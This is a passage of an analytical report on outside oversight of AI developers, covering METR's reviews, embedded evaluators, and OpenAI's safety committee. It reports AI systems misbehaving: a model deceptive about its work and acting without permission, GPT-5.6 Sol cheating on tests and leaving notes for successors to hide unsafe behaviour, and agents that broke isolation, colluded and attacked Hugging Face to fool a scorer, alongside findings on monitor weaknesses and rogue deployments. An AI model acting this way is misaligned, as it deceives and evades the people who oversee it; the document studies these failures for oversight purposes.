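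In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and sometimes continued with a task without asking the user's permission. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, and later said that doing so had really hurt it competitively. These were substantial sacrifices, but OpenAI's explanations do not make clear whether the committee demanded them, approved them or was only told about them. Outsiders would need to know this to judge the committee, because a company that holds back a model on its own initiative has not shown that anyone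 could force it to.

Not For Private Gain also questions whether the committee has enough help. Its members are part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that the non-profit had hired anyone to support their oversight. Without staff, part-time members must rely heavily on the managers they oversee to tell them what has gone wrong. The embedded evaluators who began work at OpenAI in November 2026 might give the committee another source of information.

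The coalition wanted OpenAI to publish the contract that sets out the committee's rights, and to disclose what resources the committee receives and when and how it has used its powers. A count of the delays, with a general reason for each, would not expose a security weakness or a commercial plan, and Kolter gave part of that count in open court.

Another critical assessment, *OpenAI Report Card*, says that the committee "technically exists on paper" and that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are not also on the company's board. These two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an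 acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates.

New directors rarely criticise a company so openly. However, Christiano wrote his statement as he joined and relied on public evidence, so it does not show what he may say about things he learns on the committee. He also said the world should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, a standard that most of the committee's own work does not yet meet.

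### Resignation as a source of power

An adviser who cannot veto a decision or publish an objection can still threaten to leave. The threat is most useful before the company decides, but the company has to believe it. A secure job elsewhere makes the threat more credible, as it does for British chief scientific advisers. Colleagues who would also leave strengthen it, because nine departures from a board of 12 are harder to blame on temperament than one.

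Advisers lose their access when they leave. The people who resigned from Axon's board could reveal the 8–4 vote, and former members later published a report accusing the company of breaking its promise to consult them. But they could no longer examine what Axon did next with the drone or with face matching. Resignation also tends to remove the advisers who object most strongly, and Axon could choose less critical replacements.

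Resigning in protest works less well when the evidence is secret. The public could understand the objection to armed drones in schools without seeing Axon's engineering plans. If a member of OpenAI's safety committee resigned over an unpublished test result, confidentiality might prevent them from explaining why. The public would know that something was wrong but not what, and the company could say the dispute was about management or personalities.

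The public learns even less from quiet departures. The two people missing from OpenAI's list of well-being advisers could have left in protest, for a new job or at an agreed end of term. The public learned about the dispute over erotica through a leak, and the council as a whole did not lose its access as a result. But advisers cannot count on a leak, and a company that fears one may tell them less next time.

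A right to publish is more useful because advisers can use it more than once. Axon's board won the company's promise on face matching with a public report in June 2019. That October, the board published a second report, which called for industry-wide regulation of automated number-plate readers.

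## METR's reviews of AI developers' unpublished evidence

AI developers show unpublished evidence to METR, a non-profit evaluator. Unlike OpenAI's well-being council, METR publishes its conclusions about whether the evidence supports the developers' claims. METR started as a project called ARC Evals, which tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude in March 2023, and it became a separate organisation that December.

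Many of METR's reviews are of risk reports, in which a developer argues that its models pose a stated level of risk and gives the evidence. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, all of reports by Anthropic. METR has no legal power to demand documents, so a developer can avoid a review by not asking for one.

### How METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report

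One section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered automated research. An AI model that could do AI researchers' work might help build a stronger successor, which would do still more of the work, and each round would leave people less time to check that the new model was safe. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of the company's tests of this ability were already too easy for Opus 4.6, so the argument rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

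The review began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small team at METR an unpublished supplement, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The supplement contained an internal review of the risk report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that its research was speeding up, the survey questions, and details of how the company had followed up on the answers. The team could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel.

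METR also reused evidence from its review of a separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published that review on 12 March. For the review, Anthropic had given METR a version of the report with five passages that the public text leaves out, a draft internal review of the report, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. It examined five main claims and considered separately whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning held up, and whether the claim was right. That let METR accept Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it. Most of its objections concerned the survey:

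- The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 could have picked that answer while privately putting the chance at 40%.
- Five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Anthropic went back to those five, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think there had been strong pressure, but thought that employees might feel pushed towards the reassuring answer.
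- The survey's opening told employees that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher danger level in or out, and the label on the key table referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.
- METR had run randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity, and they had left it sceptical that people can judge such effects on their own work.
- Ruling out full automation was not enough. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction of research, progress could still become dangerously fast.

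METR also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted a missing answer as a no. One of the five employees never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up.

METR needed private access to make the most damaging of these criticisms. It learned about the crude scale, the leading wording and the missing answer from unpublished material. Anyone could have questioned Anthropic's decision to go back to five employees, because Anthropic had disclosed it.

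METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original risk report. By the spring, it had its own tests of Opus 4.6, and people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Much of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its claim. METR said that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, so an adviser judging the model before its release would have needed far more from Anthropic.

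On 27 April METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review. The original judged the risk report as it then stood. The updated version assumed that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, so it dropped one significant criticism and one minor one. It kept four other significant criticisms and the same verdict. METR published both versions in May and advised readers to use the original. That was sensible, because otherwise a developer could improve its public review by correcting its report after the reviewer had found the faults.

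Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact sensitive information, but did neither. METR was free to say at any time that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide.

### The Frontier Risk Report

A review of a risk report starts from the developer's argument. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR instead set the question, asking Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

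Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while it works through a problem. Each also supplied unpublished information about what the model could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was improving. METR sorted the evidence into means (what harm agents could do), motive (whether they might attempt it) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them). It also drew on a three-week exercise at Anthropic, in which a METR staff member tested some of the systems that monitor the company's agents and found several new weaknesses.

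METR concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust against security measures and monitoring. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided what unpublished information METR could use in public. The companies had no right to approve this publication. METR sent them a draft as a courtesy a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

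METR opened the report with a redaction statement, which is a reviewer's public statement on whether the removed passages mattered to its conclusions. METR said that, apart from gaps marked in the text, no company had removed anything important to those conclusions. This is a real assurance because, if a company had cut the main evidence against its own safeguards, METR would have had to admit it or make a false statement under its own name.

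The assurance is also limited to what METR saw. A company could have withheld an entire document from METR without changing the redaction statement. METR also decided which redactions were important, which it calls a subjective judgement. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark where those details had been.

METR also acknowledged that any company could leave silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. It said it had tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a minister could learn from the report that the industry had a problem but not which company most needed to fix it.

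METR wrote in its *June 2026 progress report* that its access had let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed. It also thought assessing a whole company periodically was much more promising than assessing one model at its release. A periodic assessor would be closer to a standing science adviser.

### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

The next month METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, under weaker terms. At the top of the post, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the team would check only for confidential information, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk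 that depended on unpublished information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

OpenAI allowed METR to publish some unflattering results. METR reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. The cheating also made METR's main measurement unreliable. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes on half its attempts. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and it trusted neither figure. It instead used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so that judgment rested largely on OpenAI's word.

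METR was also reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving and that the company had shared the incidents. It reasoned that OpenAI would probably detect more serious tendencies too. About two weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI being aware of it at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The attack does not directly refute METR, because it happened during a test and METR had praised the monitoring of models in everyday internal use. However, a developer can tell an evaluator only about the incidents it has noticed.

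### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI then invited outsiders to study the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability and had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

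The investigators had planned to spend only two days on site. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked in that set for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. This kind of check addresses the worry that a developer will hand over a convenient selection well, but only if the reviewer has a second record to compare with the first.

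OpenAI still decided which questions the investigators could ask. They could study how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together up to 13 July, but not the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to fix the problems. A regulator would probably care more about the excluded subjects than about the agents' reasoning. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* notes that the investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out or confirm its claims.

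They also had no access to the model that made up about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either. In July METR had argued that outside investigators should be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A commenter on a forum copy of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI alone for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

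METR took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI supplied the evidence and about $400,000 worth of free access to its models, which were the main tool for examining that evidence. The investigators needed the models because there were more than a thousand enormous transcripts, too many to read themselves. They gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that made up the other 5% or so of the attackers. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that took them some time to catch, and it often accepted the attacking agents' view of events uncritically. The investigators saw no sign that it was lying but were not confident that they would have noticed.

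The publication terms were better than those for GPT-5.6 Sol in one respect, because OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public, which included nearly all the evidence. It limited verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. According to the redaction statement, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The investigators also edited the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. A redaction statement does not cover such changes, and readers know about them only because METR chose to mention them.

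### The second exercise, at Anthropic

METR had tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October, but the study that METR published on 5 November covers only Anthropic. It was much more intensive. METR had 11 weeks with internal test scores, data on how Anthropic trains its models, and interviews with the people who build them, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

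METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that employees who used the strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That number came from informal polls and interviews, so it deserves the same scepticism METR applied to Anthropic's survey in the spring.

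The redaction statement was very different from May's. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a respectable reason because helping competitors automate their research would add to the danger METR was studying. METR described the important redactions in general terms and included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

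The redaction statement told readers plainly how much they had to take on trust. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. So a reader can believe that METR reported its judgement faithfully and still wonder whether other specialists would have reached the same one. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR told the public that it had seen no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but outsiders cannot examine its reasons.

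In September, Cotra had warned in a personal essay that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Six weeks later METR, her employer, had to ask readers to rely on its own opaque judgement. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* reported that after the study came out, there were calls for at least the US Congress to see the full version. Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the same evidence under the same confidentiality rules, which would show whether METR's interpretation was unusual without revealing anything to competitors.

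The same day, METR published a disagreement with Anthropic. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). The disagreement matters because Anthropic plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by the time AI doubles the pace of its research. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached that point. METR can disagree publicly, but unlike the US nuclear safety board, it cannot require an answer.

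Even two reviews of the same risk report had different terms. On 20 October METR had reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. That review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions. METR had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced its new access arrangements for independent evaluators that autumn.

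### Dependence on the next invitation

METR says it needs good relations with the companies it reviews. While preparing the Frontier Risk Report, it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it objected only to redactions that seemed fairly serious. During the Hugging Face investigation, its staff knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders next time. METR says it stands by its conclusions in both cases.

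A commenter on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That seems right, even though METR does not depend on developers for money. It accepts no payment for this work, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Losing a developer's goodwill would not threaten METR's finances, but METR cannot review unpublished evidence without the developer's consent. Huawei, by contrast, could not easily do without the laboratory that examined its equipment.

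There is some evidence that METR's dependence has not made it timid. It said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and within months Anthropic gave it far more access. OpenAI invited it in after the critical findings about GPT-5.6 Sol, and in October METR reported that one of its staff and a Redwood employee had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. These companies apparently tolerate public criticism. However, in both reviews of automated research, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low. Rejecting such a conclusion about a model the company badly wanted to release would be a harder test of both METR and the company.

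METR also answers that these reviews are pilots whose terms should improve. It wants companies to give up general vetoes and keep only the right to redact, and it wants clearer standards for what a developer must show the assessor and the public. It also defends confidentiality, arguing that developers should be able to share technical details with an outsider without those details spreading further.

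METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and even among themselves they call it by an animal code name, such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR considers it a slip even to confirm that it lacks access to something, because people could work out by elimination what it does have access to. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

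These precautions can limit what the public learns. METR's policy requires staff to base any comments about developers entirely on public sources, except in official publications. A METR researcher who learns from private documents that a developer's public claims are misleading can therefore say so only in an official publication, and the developer may have the right to redact that statement.

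## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, with closer access than METR usually had for its earlier reviews. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his pledge on 12 September in an essay urging developers to slow down. He wanted evaluators to be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow Anthropic, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes him as promising "employee-like access", a phrase that critics later held against him.

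Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their AI systems could do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A company could keep the second promise by giving a single evaluator far less access than Altman had offered.

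The companies then had to negotiate terms. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work, which would protect secrets but also discourage staff from saying anything critical. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible. Anthropic said that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

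### METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October and OpenAI on 16 November. The companies have disclosed most about Anthropic's agreement with METR and OpenAI's with Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) describe METR's terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds some of the restrictions.

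| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people; Reuters gives no end date | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Anthropic's level of risk, its incidents and its practices | Four safety claims, for agreed models and periods |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Relevant code, data, training results and intermediate versions of models |
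| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Talking to staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk | Only employees OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo may suggest names |
| Redaction | Anthropic may require it, in narrow categories agreed in advance | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion |
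| If they disagree | METR can publish, and can say whether it thinks the redactions were justified | Apollo can publish its conclusions and explain how the redactions affect them |

The biggest difference is who decides what the evaluators examine. If METR's team comes across something worrying at Anthropic, it can usually follow it up. Apollo would have to show that the problem bore on one of its four claims or ask OpenAI for more access. A notable gap at Anthropic is that evaluators don't routinely get details of a model's architecture, which can affect how easily anyone can monitor it. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share such details when there is a good reason.

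The publication terms are more alike. Anthropic has no veto, and OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove something simply because it is unfavourable. But a company can still withhold a lot through redactions. After METR published a separate study in November of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this would make METR's conclusions harder for outsiders to check (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The new agreement's narrow categories for redaction may leave more of the evidence in place, depending on how broadly Anthropic interprets them.

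Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo can see the gap in the logs, it can report it. If there are no logs, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether the public hears about a failure that left no written record.

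Anthropic takes a different precaution. According to Clubic, METR's team there works apart from the rest of METR, so that even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work. This makes leaks less likely but leaves the six team members with few colleagues who can check their interpretation.

### The other evaluators

Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, and so far only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge.

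SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the evaluators learn how its models work. A right to comment would be enough to correct a newcomer's mistakes, but the right of approval also lets Anthropic block a correct finding that it dislikes.

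Anthropic planned for the consulting firm Accenture to be its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the firm's AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic said embedded evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's". A month later METR had that access, while Anthropic described its other partnerships as at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

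METR has a narrower job at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour, especially failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed, in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

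Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in a model's development, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. OpenAI must approve in advance which models, documents and researchers Transluce sees. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. This work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, and there is nothing wrong with it, but a firm that helps to fix a training run is badly placed to judge whether the run was safe.

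According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and, as in its earlier reviews, takes no fee. Mother Jones reports OpenAI's restrictions on Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire but not whether, or how much, OpenAI pays them.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

OpenAI announced the agreements soon after California sued it for 80 alleged incidents of "loss of control". ITPro quotes the company as offering assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Critics contrasted the word "some" with Altman's description, "employee-like".

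Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that evaluators could have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI had approved, and had to involve management before talking to anyone else. They also had no access to Slack, where they might have seen staff raise concerns informally. These details come from *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a summary of NPR's reporting by the Russian site Pravda.ru. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee, thought the company was treating auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks.

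OpenAI answered that the industry had no established standards for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. A spokeswoman said evaluators could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list. OpenAI called the agreements a first phase and linked them to its commitments under the White House accord. It had already signalled in September that it wanted defined projects, when it said developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing.

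The critics are right about the wording, since an employee does not normally need a manager's involvement to ask a colleague a question. OpenAI's answer is a reason for starting small, but it does not show that the company has kept Altman's promise. Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier without waiting for standards. Mowshowitz makes the fairest criticism, that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible evaluators for valuable work but still fell short of the pledge. The agreements plausibly satisfy the accord, but only because it requires so little.

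### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's proposal is that evaluators should test specific safety claims and report publicly on each. This partly answers Ajeya Cotra's complaint that companies' claims are too high-level to verify or disprove. At OpenAI the claims concern subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert.
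2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, someone would be able to detect the reasoning.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the other three. It will start with training data, flagged behaviour, the monitoring systems and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. It can also run its own tests on intermediate versions of the models. The reports will set out Apollo's methods and the questions it could not assess.

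The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model can hide its reasoning, a clean record of internal use may only mean that the monitors missed something. The second claim is also weaker because good behaviour in a test is limited evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested, according to UA.News.

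There is already some reason to doubt the first claim, at least for one model. OpenAI found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol had begun to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator with the training records could try to find out whether OpenAI's reward system had encouraged this, while one with only the finished model could see the behaviour but would have to guess at its cause.

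Testing cannot prove any of these claims, though a single clear counterexample could disprove one. A favourable report will be only as reliable as Apollo's search is thorough, so its account of the questions it could not assess matters as much as its verdict. The claims also cover only particular models and periods, and Apollo's appointment lasts four months. A minister or director relying on the reports a year later would need someone to repeat the work on newer models. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure.

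### Accenture's business with Anthropic

Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership on 18 September and is paying for the work. It cited the "importance and urgency" of the task, but said long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

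On the same day, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on what would make embedded evaluation credible. They wanted each developer to have several evaluators, with access equal to that of highly privileged employees and unfiltered communication with company boards. They also argued that evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the companies they examine.

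Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out. The letter's signatories objected to fees only if they depend on the findings. The joint business is a more serious problem than the fee. A report that put customers off Claude could cost Accenture sales, so Accenture has a reason to want Claude to look safe even if Anthropic pays the evaluation fee whatever Accenture finds.

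Anthropic sees an advantage in Accenture's experience, since the firm knows how businesses use AI and may notice practical faults that a research non-profit would miss. Accenture is also a very large company that may not depend much on one partner, and it plans to evaluate other developers too. These are good reasons to hire Accenture as a tester but weaker reasons to call it independent. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include financial and operational independence from the company being evaluated. Huawei also paid its examiners, but a board chaired by a British official published the findings, whereas Anthropic has kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

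The letter's signatories have interests of their own. Some run evaluation organisations, and a rule against other business would exclude a competitor. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many members of the forum behind the letter grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI catastrophe, and that the same people recur on their boards. For example, one METR board member was previously a founding adviser at Transluce. AFP reported that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, doubts METR's independence because it has links with people who work for or have invested in Anthropic. METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it.

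These ties are less worrying than Accenture's in one way, because Anthropic cannot punish METR for a harsh report by cancelling a business partnership. But organisations that share donors and former colleagues may also share assumptions, which matters when the evidence is ambiguous and secret. Agreement between two such evaluators is therefore less reassuring than it looks. The signatories' demand for evaluators with differing viewpoints is a sensible remedy, provided that it extends to people outside their circle. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but did not want a handful of organisations to control oversight.

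The evaluators have not been able to insist on their own conditions. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce accepted an agreement that lets OpenAI choose what Transluce sees.

### How much six people can read

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal reviews, incident reports and test results.

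Auditors rarely read everything, and Krell is right that this team cannot. A random sample works well for finding common problems. If one record in 20 shows an employee skipping a safety check, a sample of 300 will almost certainly include an example. The failures that matter most in AI safety may well be rare, and rare problems are much harder to find. If one record in 10,000 shows a serious failure, the same sample has only about a 3% chance of including one, and the evaluators would need to read roughly 30,000 records to have a 95% chance.

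Evaluators can use AI to search the records, but the investigators of the Hugging Face attack often found the AI's analysis unreliable. The problem goes beyond that case. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues explain in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that an evaluator has to study everything an agent did, not just the outcome, because the agent may have taken a shortcut. Agents produce far too many records for people to study unaided, and the tools used to read them also need testing. Evaluators can partly test a tool by planting known failures among the records and counting how many it finds, but it may still miss a failure nobody has thought of.

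A narrow scope like Apollo's makes the reading more manageable, and so does help from employees, which a small team depends on. An engineer who remembers a strange result can quickly direct an evaluator to the right record and describe the meeting at which someone decided not to investigate it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI had told him he was being dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, but that it had not said what he did wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced. He believed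 the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to mean the company suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned the remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

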